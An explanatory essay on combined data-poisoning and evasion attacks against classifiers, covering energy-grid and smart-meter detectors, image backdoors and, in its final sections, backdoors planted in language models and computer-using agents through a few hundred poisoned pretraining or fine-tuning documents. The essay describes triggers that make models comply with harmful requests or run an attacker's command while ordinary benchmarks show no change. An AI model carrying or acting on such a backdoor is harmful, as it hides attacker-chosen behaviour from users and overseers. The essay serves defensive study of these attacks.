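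The aware defender's rule depends on α, and she may have the wrong value. Suppose the attacker adds 200 heads to 1,000 genuine flips, so that α is 1/6, but she believes it is 1/11. She removes up to 109 of the 1,200 flips. Even if she removes 109 heads, 36% of the remaining flips are heads, so with a small λ she rejects genuine sequences, just as the unaware defender does.

Overestimating the poisoning rate leads to false negatives instead. If the attacker adds 100 heads and the defender allows for a poisoning rate of 1/6, she accepts any sequence with about 24% to 44% heads. The attacker then has to change only 6.4% of the flips in a Y sequence, compared with 10% if she had known the true rate.

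### When the attacker replaces genuine records

Barni and Tondi also solve a harsher version, in which the attacker chooses a fraction α of the reference records and replaces them with fakes. The reference keeps its length, and he can remove the genuine records that hinder him most. The condition for him to win is now

Σ |V(i) − X(i)| ≤ 4α

With 1,000 genuine flips, 300 of them heads, the attacker can replace 100 tails with heads, so that the reference contains 400 heads. The defender knows that he may have replaced 100 records. He could have replaced heads with tails, in which case there were originally 500 heads, so she has to accept 50%. Y therefore passes at a poisoning rate of α = 1/10 instead of 1/6. If the attacker may also change a tenth of the test flips, he needs a rate of only 1/20.

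Even if the defender could identify and discard the 100 planted heads, she would not fully repair this reference. She would have 300 heads in 900 flips, or 33% instead of 30%, because the missing records were all tails.

An unaware defender again avoids false negatives up to a higher α than an aware one. Replacing tails with heads raises the share of heads in her reference to 0.3 + α, so she accepts unaltered Y sequences once α reaches 1/5. If the attacker can also change a tenth of the test flips, she accepts Y sequences once α reaches 1/10. As before, she loses control of false positives at a much lower α.

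For coins, Barni and Tondi print the blinding level in this version as a quarter of the difference in the probability of heads, but it should be half. Their general formula is a quarter of the L1 distance, and for coins the L1 distance is twice that difference. Their formula for the security margin also reaches zero at half the difference. In their example, where the coins land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7, the level is therefore 0.2, not the printed 0.1.

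### Conditions on the result

The theorem assumes memoryless sources, in which each symbol is independent of the ones before it. Photographs violate this assumption because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Barni and Tondi suggest extending the analysis to some sources with memory and to continuous measurements.

The defender also looks only at symbol frequencies. This loses nothing if the source is memoryless and nobody tampers with its output, but an attacker's changes can leave a pattern in the order of the symbols. If he turned heads into tails only in the first half of a Y sequence, the two halves would have different shares of heads, and a defender who compared them could detect the change. Barni and Tondi acknowledge that an attack may introduce dependence between symbols, so they explicitly assume that the defender uses only frequencies. A careful attacker could avoid leaving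 such a pattern by spreading his changes at random.

The results apply in the limit of very long sequences, and the correction to the threshold shows how long the sequences may need to be. With two symbols, 1,000 genuine reference records and a test sequence of 1,000, the correction is about 0.04. The rule then rejects everything unless λ is above 0.04, which means allowing fewer than one false positive in a trillion. At these lengths, a defender would do better to set her threshold by simulation. The poisoning rates at which the attacker wins would then be only approximate, and the defender's error rates would change gradually around them instead of jumping from 0 to 100%.

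The attacker in this model never alters test sequences that come from X. If he did, he might make the defender reject genuine sequences even if she correctly accounted for the poisoned reference. Barni and Tondi leave that case to future work, along with attacks that delete reference records without adding any.

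## An energy control system under both attacks

Few experiments vary poisoning and evasion together. One of them concerns a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), which coordinates small devices on the electricity grid, such as solar panels and batteries. Each device connects to the grid through an inverter, and the DERMS sends the inverter commands that set how much power it delivers. An attacker who falsifies these commands can cause voltage disturbances that damage equipment. In *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024) tested a detector of false commands on the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard simulated grid.

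### What the detector decides

The detector runs at the inverter, because an attacker who has taken over the central software could make false commands look legitimate there. It predicts each command from local measurements:

expected command = α₁ + α₂ × active load + α₃ × reactive load + α₄ × maximum output

If the actual command differs from the expected one by more than a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm.

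The defender has two data sets. D1 contains 1,000 unlabelled records of measurements and commands, and the attacker poisons 10% or 30% of them by changing the commands. D2, which the attacker cannot alter, contains 200 records that experts have checked and labelled, 20% of them anomalies. The percentage by which the attacker changes a command is called the poisoning magnitude in D1 and the evasion magnitude during operation. Each magnitude is 40%, 70% or 100%, plus a little noise.

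A spammer disguises a message that is already spam, but here a command is harmless until the attacker changes it. The evasion magnitude is therefore the size of the attack itself rather than a perturbation budget. A larger budget never hurts an attacker who knows the detector, because he need not use all of it, but a larger false command may be easier to notice.

The baseline, an earlier detector by Jain, Sahani and Liu, fits the four coefficients to D1 by least squares, as though the data were clean, and then tunes τ on D2. Its defender is only partly unaware of the attacks, because she expects false commands during operation but not in her training data. She can use the trusted labels to adjust the threshold to a distorted model without knowing why it is distorted.

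### How poisoning hides a false command

In a constructed example, conditions never change and the right command is always 100. The attacker raises 30% of the commands in D1, and least squares predicts the average of the commands it is fitted to.

| Poisoned commands raised by | Prediction | Error for a genuine command | Error for 140 | Error for 170 | Error for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 112 | 12 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
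| 70% | 121 | 21 | 19 | 49 | 79 |
| 100% | 130 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In the last two rows, a genuine command looks more suspicious than a false command of 140, so no threshold can catch the false command without also flagging the genuine ones. If the attacker poisons only 10% of the records, the prediction never exceeds 110 and every false command still stands out.

### The defence

The proposed defence assumes that some commands in D1 are false and looks for coefficients that fit the rest:

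1. Start with a trial threshold τ and a trial penalty λ.
2. Fit the coefficients to D1, allowing a correction δᵢ to each command, by minimising ½ Σ (expected − actual + δᵢ)² + λ Σ |δᵢ|.
3. Apply the fitted detector to D2 and measure how badly its alarms match the experts' labels.
4. Adjust λ and τ slightly in the direction that reduces this mismatch, and return to step 2.

The penalty leaves a record uncorrected if its error is below λ. For a larger error, the correction equals the amount beyond λ. This is equivalent to using the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. A record's influence on the fit therefore stops growing once its error reaches λ. In the last row of the example, a λ of 5 would lower the prediction from 130 to about 102.

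Steps 3 and 4 choose λ by its effect on detection, where earlier methods left the choice to the designer.

### The grid of results

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The gap is the defence's accuracy minus the baseline's.

| Evasion | Poisoning | Baseline, 10% poisoned | Defence, 10% poisoned | Gap | Baseline, 30% poisoned | Defence, 30% poisoned | Gap |
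|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 85.3 (2.5) | 86.4 (2.4) | 1.1 | 81.5 (3.6) | 82.8 (3.4) | 1.3 |
| 40% | 70% | 82.9 (3.5) | 84.4 (3.7) | 1.5 | 75.3 (5.4) | 82.6 (4.1) | 7.3 |
| 40% | 100% | 82.5 (3.2) | 85.1 (3.1) | 2.6 | 71.1 (3.6) | 83.6 (2.4) | 12.5 |
| 70% | 40% | 93.6 (3.9) | 93.8 (3.8) | 0.2 | 91.8 (3.6) | 94.1 (2.2) | 2.3 |
| 70% | 70% | 93.8 (2.1) | 94.5 (2.5) | 0.7 | 87.5 (4.2) | 95.0 (1.3) | 7.5 |
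| 70% | 100% | 91.1 (1.3) | 92.6 (1.8) | 1.5 | 76.9 (9.9) | 93.4 (2.3) | 16.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 92.2 (3.3) | 93.1 (2.5) | 0.9 | 93.7 (3.0) | 94.0 (2.8) | 0.3 |
| 100% | 70% | 95.0 (1.4) | 95.4 (1.7) | 0.4 | 89.2 (4.0) | 92.0 (3.5) | 2.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 93.4 (2.1) | 94.6 (2.0) | 1.2 | 83.5 (4.9) | 92.9 (2.5) | 9.4 |

If the runs are independent, the standard error of a gap is between 0.7 and 3.2 points, depending on the cell. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to twice its standard error. With 30% of D1 poisoned, five gaps (7.3, 12.5, 7.5, 16.5 and 9.4 points) are clearly larger than that. The other four could easily be due to chance.

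With 10% poisoned, eight of the nine gaps are within the noise, and the ninth (1.5 points, at 70% evasion and 100% poisoning) is barely outside it. But all nine favour the defence, by 1.1 points on average, so it may have a small real advantage there too.

### What accuracy hides

If a fifth of the test commands are false, as in D2, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time. The baseline's accuracy is below 80% in three cells, and the defence's 83% against small false commands is only slightly better.

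Precision and recall should show how many false commands each detector catches, but the printed values do not fit the formulas in the paper. In one cell the defence has a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 85.5%. With a fifth of commands false, the formulas would then give an accuracy of 96.4%, but the paper prints 93.8%. The figures do fit if precision and recall are averages over the two classes, genuine and false. On that reading, accuracy and recall together give approximate detection rates for the runs with 30% of D1 poisoned:

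| Evasion | Poisoning | False commands caught, baseline | False commands caught, defence | Genuine commands flagged, baseline | Genuine commands flagged, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 70% | 5% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| 40% | 100% | 8% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 3% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 29% | 66% | 11% | 0% |
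| 100% | 40% | 68% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 70% | 56% | 66% | 3% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 46% | 63% | 7% | 0% |

In the second and third rows, the baseline flags genuine commands more often than false ones. The same two combinations cause this reversal in the constructed example. The defence avoids the reversal but still misses at least 70% of the small false commands, which its accuracy of about 83% does not reveal.

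### Why accuracy is higher against larger attacks

When the evasion magnitude rises from 40% to 70%, accuracy rises in all 12 comparisons, six for each detector. Ul Abdeen and colleagues say this is because a larger change easily exceeds the threshold even if the model predicts poorly. The detection rates support this, since the defence catches about a quarter of the false commands at 40% and two-thirds at 70%.

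This explanation does not account for the results between 70% and 100%, where accuracy falls in five of the 12 comparisons, though mostly by less than the noise, and the defence still catches only about two-thirds of the false commands. One possible reason is that the attack changes each command by a percentage of its value. Doubling the command to an almost idle battery changes it very little in absolute terms, so a detector with a fixed threshold would miss it. The published results do not separate large commands from small ones, so they cannot confirm this.

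Only the baseline clearly gets worse as the poisoning magnitude rises, and only when the attacker poisons 30% of D1. Between 40% and 70% poisoning, the defence improves in three of six comparisons, and only one of those improvements exceeds the noise. The paper, however, describes the defence as often improving slightly over this range, because larger deviations are easier to recognise, and then declining slightly in some cases. One would expect roughly constant accuracy from the Huber loss, since it caps each record's influence.

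A larger attack can do more undetected damage even when the classifier is more accurate against it. With 30% of D1 poisoned at 100%, the baseline misses about 92% of the false commands at 40% evasion and 54% at 100% evasion. If the missed commands are of typical size, multiplying each miss rate by the size of the change gives an average undetected change of 37% of the command at 40% evasion and 54% at 100% evasion.

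### Smart meters judged by lost revenue

*Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that measured harm directly and varied both attacks on readings from 200 real smart meters. This weakens the claim by ul Abdeen and colleagues that they began the study of joint attacks, although the meters report consumption and do not receive commands.

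The detector compares a daily statistic of all the meters with its usual value for that date, and learns an upper and a lower threshold for the accumulated deviations. In one form of poisoning, the attacker makes some meters under-report for three months of the first training year. This lowers the lower threshold and also raises the upper one, because the usual value is an average over the years. The false readings pull that average down, so the correct readings from the second year look too high. Afterwards the attacker can either under-report or over-report without being detected.

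Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure an attack's harm by the electricity that the utility fails to bill while the attack goes undetected. If 100 meters each under-report by 200 watts and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility loses $57.60 a day. By this measure, a larger evasion that stays within the thresholds always does more harm.

They compared several loss functions for learning the thresholds, including the Huber loss and the Cauchy loss. Once a record's error becomes large, its influence shrinks under the Cauchy loss but stays constant under the Huber loss. With half the meters poisoned by an average of 200 watts, a version of the Cauchy loss that weights errors above and below the threshold differently gave the lowest losses across the evasion strengths they tried.

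### How far the energy results reach

In the energy experiment, the gap between the two detectors is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by not knowing about the poisoning. It covers only the poisoning because both defenders expect false commands during operation, and it is rough because the proposed defence may not be the best response to the poisoning. The gap does not measure the total loss, since the experiment has no accuracy figure for a detector trained on clean data.

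A simpler defence might do as well. The defender could ignore D1 and fit her model only to the records in D2 that experts have confirmed as normal. There are about 160 of these, which is plenty for fitting four coefficients. The experiment does not include this option. Paudice and colleagues' defender could similarly have relied on her trusted emails.

The attacker also does not try to exploit the defence. He changes commands by fixed percentages, whereas an attacker who knew λ could look for smaller changes that do more damage. He does not change the measurements in D1, and the corrections δᵢ apply only to commands. The results come from one simulated grid, so the 16.5-point gap is weak evidence of how much other control systems would lose.

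In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of poisoning on a water-treatment benchmark. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings, then added attack readings to the training set and presented them as normal. They report the number added as a percentage of the clean training set's size. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

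| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1, up to 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The local outlier factor detector scores a reading by how densely its nearest neighbours are packed. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings cut its F1 from 0.876 to about 0.398, even though the defender tuned her threshold on trusted labelled data, as in the energy experiment.

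The fall is probably larger than a new attack would cause. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings for most of their detectors at random, and acknowledge that readings adjacent in time could end up in different sets. Some of the planted readings may therefore be near-copies of attack readings in the test data, so a detector that relies on neighbours would find close matches for those attacks in its training data.

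Other recent work on comparable systems also tends to test one attack at a time. Marina, Lehane and Shah (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, altered the inputs to programs that manage mobile networks, and their attack remained effective against adversarial training. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, tested poisoning. They disturbed the known signals from which a wireless receiver keeps relearning the state of its channel, but did not alter the messages themselves. The poisoning did more harm to receivers designed to adapt quickly.

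## Neural networks and language models with planted triggers

The attacker in the energy experiment chose his poisoned records and his false commands independently, but an attacker can also design the two attacks to work together. In a backdoor attack, he adds training records that teach a classifier to give a particular response whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in an image or an odd string of characters in a text. Later he puts the trigger into an input, and the classifier gives that response.

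Neither the poisoning nor the trigger does much alone, because a classifier trained on clean data has not learned to react to the trigger, and a poisoned classifier behaves normally without it. With a successful backdoor, the interaction between the two accounts for nearly all of the loss. In the bell-curve example, the interaction accounted for only 2.1 of the 12.5 points lost, because each attack also did damage by itself.

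*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives typical figures. With 5% of the training data poisoned, an ordinarily trained network gave the attacker's label to every input that contained the trigger. Its error on ordinary test inputs was 1%, the same as without poisoning.

### Why ordinary test accuracy gives no warning

If a share π of inputs contains the trigger, the classifier's overall error is a mixture:

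overall error = (1 − π) × error without the trigger + π × error with the trigger

Suppose a spam filter errs on 2% of messages without the trigger, whether or not it has a backdoor. The backdoored version accepts every message with the trigger, and only spam contains it, so the filter gets all of those messages wrong. If one message in 10,000 has the trigger, the overall error is 0.9999 × 2% + 0.0001 × 100%, or about 2.01%. The backdoor therefore raises the average error by only about 0.01 percentage points.

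A test on 10,000 messages has a typical sampling error of 0.14 points, about 14 times that rise. The defender would need about eight million labelled messages for the rise to be twice the sampling error, assuming her test mail contains the trigger. Her test data normally come from before the attack, so π is zero and the second term disappears, however many messages she tests. If she knew the trigger, she could find the backdoor by adding it to ten spam messages.

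Cross-validation on the poisoned data doesn't reveal the backdoor either. In the bell-curve example, it gave a suspiciously high error because the classifier couldn't fit the planted records, but a backdoored classifier fits them perfectly. If 5% of the records are planted and the filter gives each one its false label, the measured error falls from 2% to 1.9%.

Once the filter is in use, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears. The next table adds an aware defender, who knows the trigger and flags every message that contains it. The trigger does not affect the clean filter, which misclassifies 2% of all mail.

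| Share of mail with the trigger | Clean filter | Unaware defender | Aware defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the test data) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| 10% | 2% | 11.8% | 1.8% |

In the last row, the total loss is 9.8 points. The loss from the attack itself is −0.2 points, because a defender who recognises the trigger can use it to identify the spam, and the loss from unawareness is 10 points. This split assumes that the defender knows the exact trigger. A defender who only suspects a backdoor may do hardly better than an unaware one.

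### When the two attacks reinforce each other

Early backdoor attacks fixed the trigger first and then trained the network to respond to it. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studies what an attacker gains by optimising the altered input and the poisoned network together. The attacker may change either or both, but altering an image makes it look less like the original, and altering the network makes it err on other images. The method improves one while holding the other fixed, then swaps, and repeats this until neither improves.

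This attacker supplies the defender with a ready-made network, so he has more control than an attacker who can only add training records. The experiments used four image collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesions and traffic signs.

Pang and colleagues found that a little of one kind of change could replace a lot of the other. On the traffic signs, an attacker could cut the damage to other images by about half by using 5% of the image change that evasion alone would need. This damage was already small, as poisoning alone lowered accuracy on other images by 0.27 points on the traffic signs and 3.8 points on the ImageNet photographs.

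Their explanation is geometric. To make the network misclassify an unaltered image, the attacker has to bend the boundary between two classes until it reaches that image. This creates a bulge, and every other image inside it changes class too. Moving the image part of the way towards the boundary reduces the size of the bulge needed. In their idealised model with 50 dimensions, the volume of a shallow bulge grows roughly as its height to the power 25.5, so moving the image a tenth of the way reduces the bulge's volume by about 93%.

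The second finding is that the combined attack achieves more than either part alone. For the skin lesions, the network's average confidence in the attacker's chosen label was about 25% with altered images alone, about 40% with poisoning alone, and more than 80% with both. These figures are confidences, not error rates, and some increase was inevitable because the joint attack used the full budgets of the other two.

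The combined effect of the two attacks exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but this is weaker evidence that they reinforce each other than it seems. Neural networks add up evidence on a scale closer to log-odds than to probability. Suppose a classifier initially assigns 1% confidence to the wrong label for an image, and one attack alone raises this to 25% and the other alone to 40%. If their effects on the log-odds simply add, the two together raise it to 96%. The extra errors harm the defender whether or not the attacks reinforce each other.

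Splitting the attack between poisoning the network and altering the input also makes it harder to detect. On the ImageNet photographs, one method of checking the network detected 63% of attacks that relied on poisoning alone. When the attacker moved part of the change into the image, that method detected only 44%, while a method that checks images went from detecting 17% to 53%. On CIFAR-10, three methods detected 29%, 43% and 29% of balanced attacks. Pang and colleagues also built a detector that combined evidence from the network and the input, but it did only slightly better than checking inputs alone.

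### Poisoning a classifier built to resist altered inputs

A defender who expects evasion may use adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to cause errors. This can also stop a simple backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, the trigger worked at most 5% of the time on adversarially trained networks, compared with 100% on ordinary ones.

A defender could also have seen signs of the poisoning in the training error, but not in the test error. With 5% poison, the adversarially trained network had a training error of 7% and a test error of only 3%, probably because it couldn't fit the planted records, whose labels depended on a small mark that the training had taught it to ignore.

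A stronger attacker can get round this defence. When Pang and colleagues adversarially retrained their poisoned skin-lesion network, attacks that altered only the image succeeded less than 40% of the time. The joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though its limit on image changes was one-thirtieth as large.

#### Better ordinary accuracy, worse robustness

An attacker can also use poisoning to weaken a defense against evasion, without planting a trigger. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, slightly altered every image in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the labels correct. The defender then trained adversarially, expecting evasion but not poisoning. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and both the poisoning and the later evasion could change each value by up to 8. The last column gives accuracy under the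 strongest evasion tested.

| Training data | Change the defender trains against | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

Poisoning lowered accuracy on altered images by 11.6 points and raised accuracy on ordinary images by 5.9 points. A defender who chose between data sets by accuracy on ordinary images would have picked the poisoned one. The same happened on three other image collections.

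Tao and colleagues explain this with a model in which an item has one strong feature and many weak ones. In a constructed example, the class y is +1 or −1, the strong feature averages y, and 300 weak features average 0.1y each. All the features vary independently with a standard deviation of one third. An evader can shift every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class, so the weak features average −0.1y and indicate the wrong class.

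Adversarial training on clean data solves the problem. A learner who allows for a shift of 0.2 sees that the weak features can mislead her and relies on the strong one. The poisoner therefore shifts every feature in the training data by 0.2 toward the correct label. The weak features now average 0.3y, and still average 0.1y after the worst shift the learner allows for, so she concludes that they are safe to use.

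| Training data and shift the learner allows for | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy on altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Poisoned, 0.2 | almost 100% | 0.05% |
| Poisoned, 0.3 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Allowing for 0.3 is enough here because it cancels the weak features entirely. In general, a defender who trains against twice the attacker's budget is safe from this kind of poisoning. The poisoner and the evader can each move an image by at most the budget, so an original image altered by the evader is never more than twice the budget away from its poisoned version.

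In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender who trained against changes of 14 represents one who knows of the poisoning. On altered images, she scores 13.2 points higher than the defender who does not know of it and 1.6 points higher than the defender with clean data. The whole loss therefore comes from not knowing of the poisoning, though the extra 1.6 points may simply reflect her larger training budget. In exchange, she loses 8 points of accuracy on unaltered images compared with the unaware defender.

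The attack requires control of almost all the data. When 80% of the training images were clean, accuracy under a somewhat weaker evasion was 50.6%, almost the same as with entirely clean data. An outsider who contributes a few records would therefore do little damage this way. Tao and colleagues have in mind an organisation that releases a data set but doesn't want competitors to build a robust classifier from it.

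Other papers report even larger falls in robustness. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy on altered images from 51.7% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would achieve 10%. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged but made networks more sensitive to any disturbance. Random noise alone reduced one poisoned network's accuracy to 45%, so this kind of poisoning can do damage even if nobody attacks the defender's inputs.

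#### Guarantees that shrink

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the winning label has a large enough majority, no small change to the input can overturn it. The guarantee holds for any change up to the certified radius:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32.

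Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked the ship class of CIFAR-10 by altering its training images too slightly for people to notice. They tested three ways of training a network for randomized smoothing: adding random noise to the images, maximising the certified radius directly (MACER), and adversarial training on the smoothed classifier (SmoothAdv). Certified accuracy is the share of ships that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero.

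| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

The guarantee still holds after poisoning, since the classifier's label stays the same within the certified radius, but the radius is smaller and the label is more often wrong. Unlike a backdoor, this attack is visible on clean test images if the defender looks at each class separately. If she looks only at the average over ten equally common classes, and the other nine are unaffected, the 59-point fall for ships appears as a fall of about 6 points.

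The attacker also has to anticipate the defence. Poison designed for ordinary training cut accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4% when the defender trained that way, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when she added random noise.

A defender can instead seek a guarantee that covers the training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates the accuracy that a model is guaranteed to keep under any poisoning within a given limit. When an eye-scan classifier was trained further on new data in batches of 6,000 images, allowing for small changes to about 500 images per batch was enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy below the model's earlier accuracy, so the defender could no longer be sure that the new data had helped. Actual attacks may do much less damage than these limits allow.

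### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, by training on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to that collection. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption larger models would be harder to poison.

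Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter. The text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times.

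They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have hidden a dilution effect. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective.

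The same pattern held for poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the model still behaved normally without it. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed.

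The experiment that trained models from scratch tested only three document counts, which placed the minimum between 100 and 250 for every model size. The "near-constant" minimum could therefore have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest. A large increase is unlikely, though, because the backdoors also appeared after models of different sizes had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially when the training data contained 500.

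#### Why dilution does not help

Clean data weaken a bell-curve attack because honest records pull the average back, but they don't weaken an attack that uses a rare trigger. Suppose a simple learner estimates how often gibberish follows a certain phrase by counting across every document that contains the phrase. If only the 250 poisoned documents contain it, the learner will conclude that gibberish always follows, whether the rest of the collection holds a million documents or a billion. The relevant poisoning rate is the share of poisoned documents among those *with the trigger*, which is 100% in both cases. Clean data would weaken the attack if the trigger were also common in honest documents.

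Neural networks do not count in this way, and a learner that only counted would need fewer than 250 examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network must train on poisoned text for a certain number of successive steps before it learns the behaviour.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, stating the risk as a poisoning rate is misleading. A rate of 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here, about 620 times the 250 that were enough. A percentage also overstates what filtering achieves. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 25,000 still gets 250 through.

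The poisoning rate is still the right measure for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of a model's training text and found that perplexity on clean text rose by about C × ε^a, where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

In a smooth model the exponent would be 2, because a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat around its minimum. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful information. In their solvable model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data are limited and 2 − 2/q when they are ample, where a smaller q means more extreme examples. With q = 4, halving the poisoning rate reduces the damage by 37% when data are limited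 and by 65% when they are ample.

This also helps explain why a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact. A few hundred documents are far too small a share of the training text to affect the model's general quality, but they can be the only text from which it learns how to respond to the trigger.

#### Whether the result extends to more harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues list two main limits. First, they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives realistic safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Second, they studied only simple behaviours, and harder ones might need more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that producing gibberish is much easier than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading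 ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, address both limits. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was running a program of the attacker's choice. They gave the agent each task 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once.

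| Parameters | Trigger: a company's name in a file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived all later training, and larger models were more vulnerable on the same amount of text. The reported success rates are higher than they would be for a single try, because they count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works. A rate of 92.7% by this measure is compatible with an average of only about 8% per try. That would still be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

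Ordinary tests again gave no warning. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks with poisoning and 58.3% without.

The amount of poison needed did depend on the behaviour. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on only 1.4% of tasks. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the models and later training differed and the 1.4% comes from one training run, but it shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

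With the file-path trigger, poisoning alone causes the harm, because employees of the named company type such paths in their ordinary work and the attacker doesn't need to alter any input. In the mixture formula, π is then close to zero for most users and may be close to one for the targeted company. An error rate averaged over all users would not show this difference, even if it included every triggered request.

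*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied the poisoning of adapters, small sets of extra weights that users add to an existing model. Planting a backdoor took fewer poisoned examples with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer. For most of the low poison counts, the larger model had only three training runs, and for the high counts it had only one, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

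#### Watching what the agent does

Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering the training text can solve the problem, since the poisoned documents can look like ordinary prose and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting what the agent may do, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. The defender then has to recognise a dangerous command but doesn't need to know the trigger.

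Such checks might reveal a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. On tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries, and the clean agents never ran it. An average score would not show so small a difference, but a single unexplained command to download and run a program would be reason to investigate. In many of the tests, the command never appeared without the trigger, so not finding it would not prove that an agent was safe.
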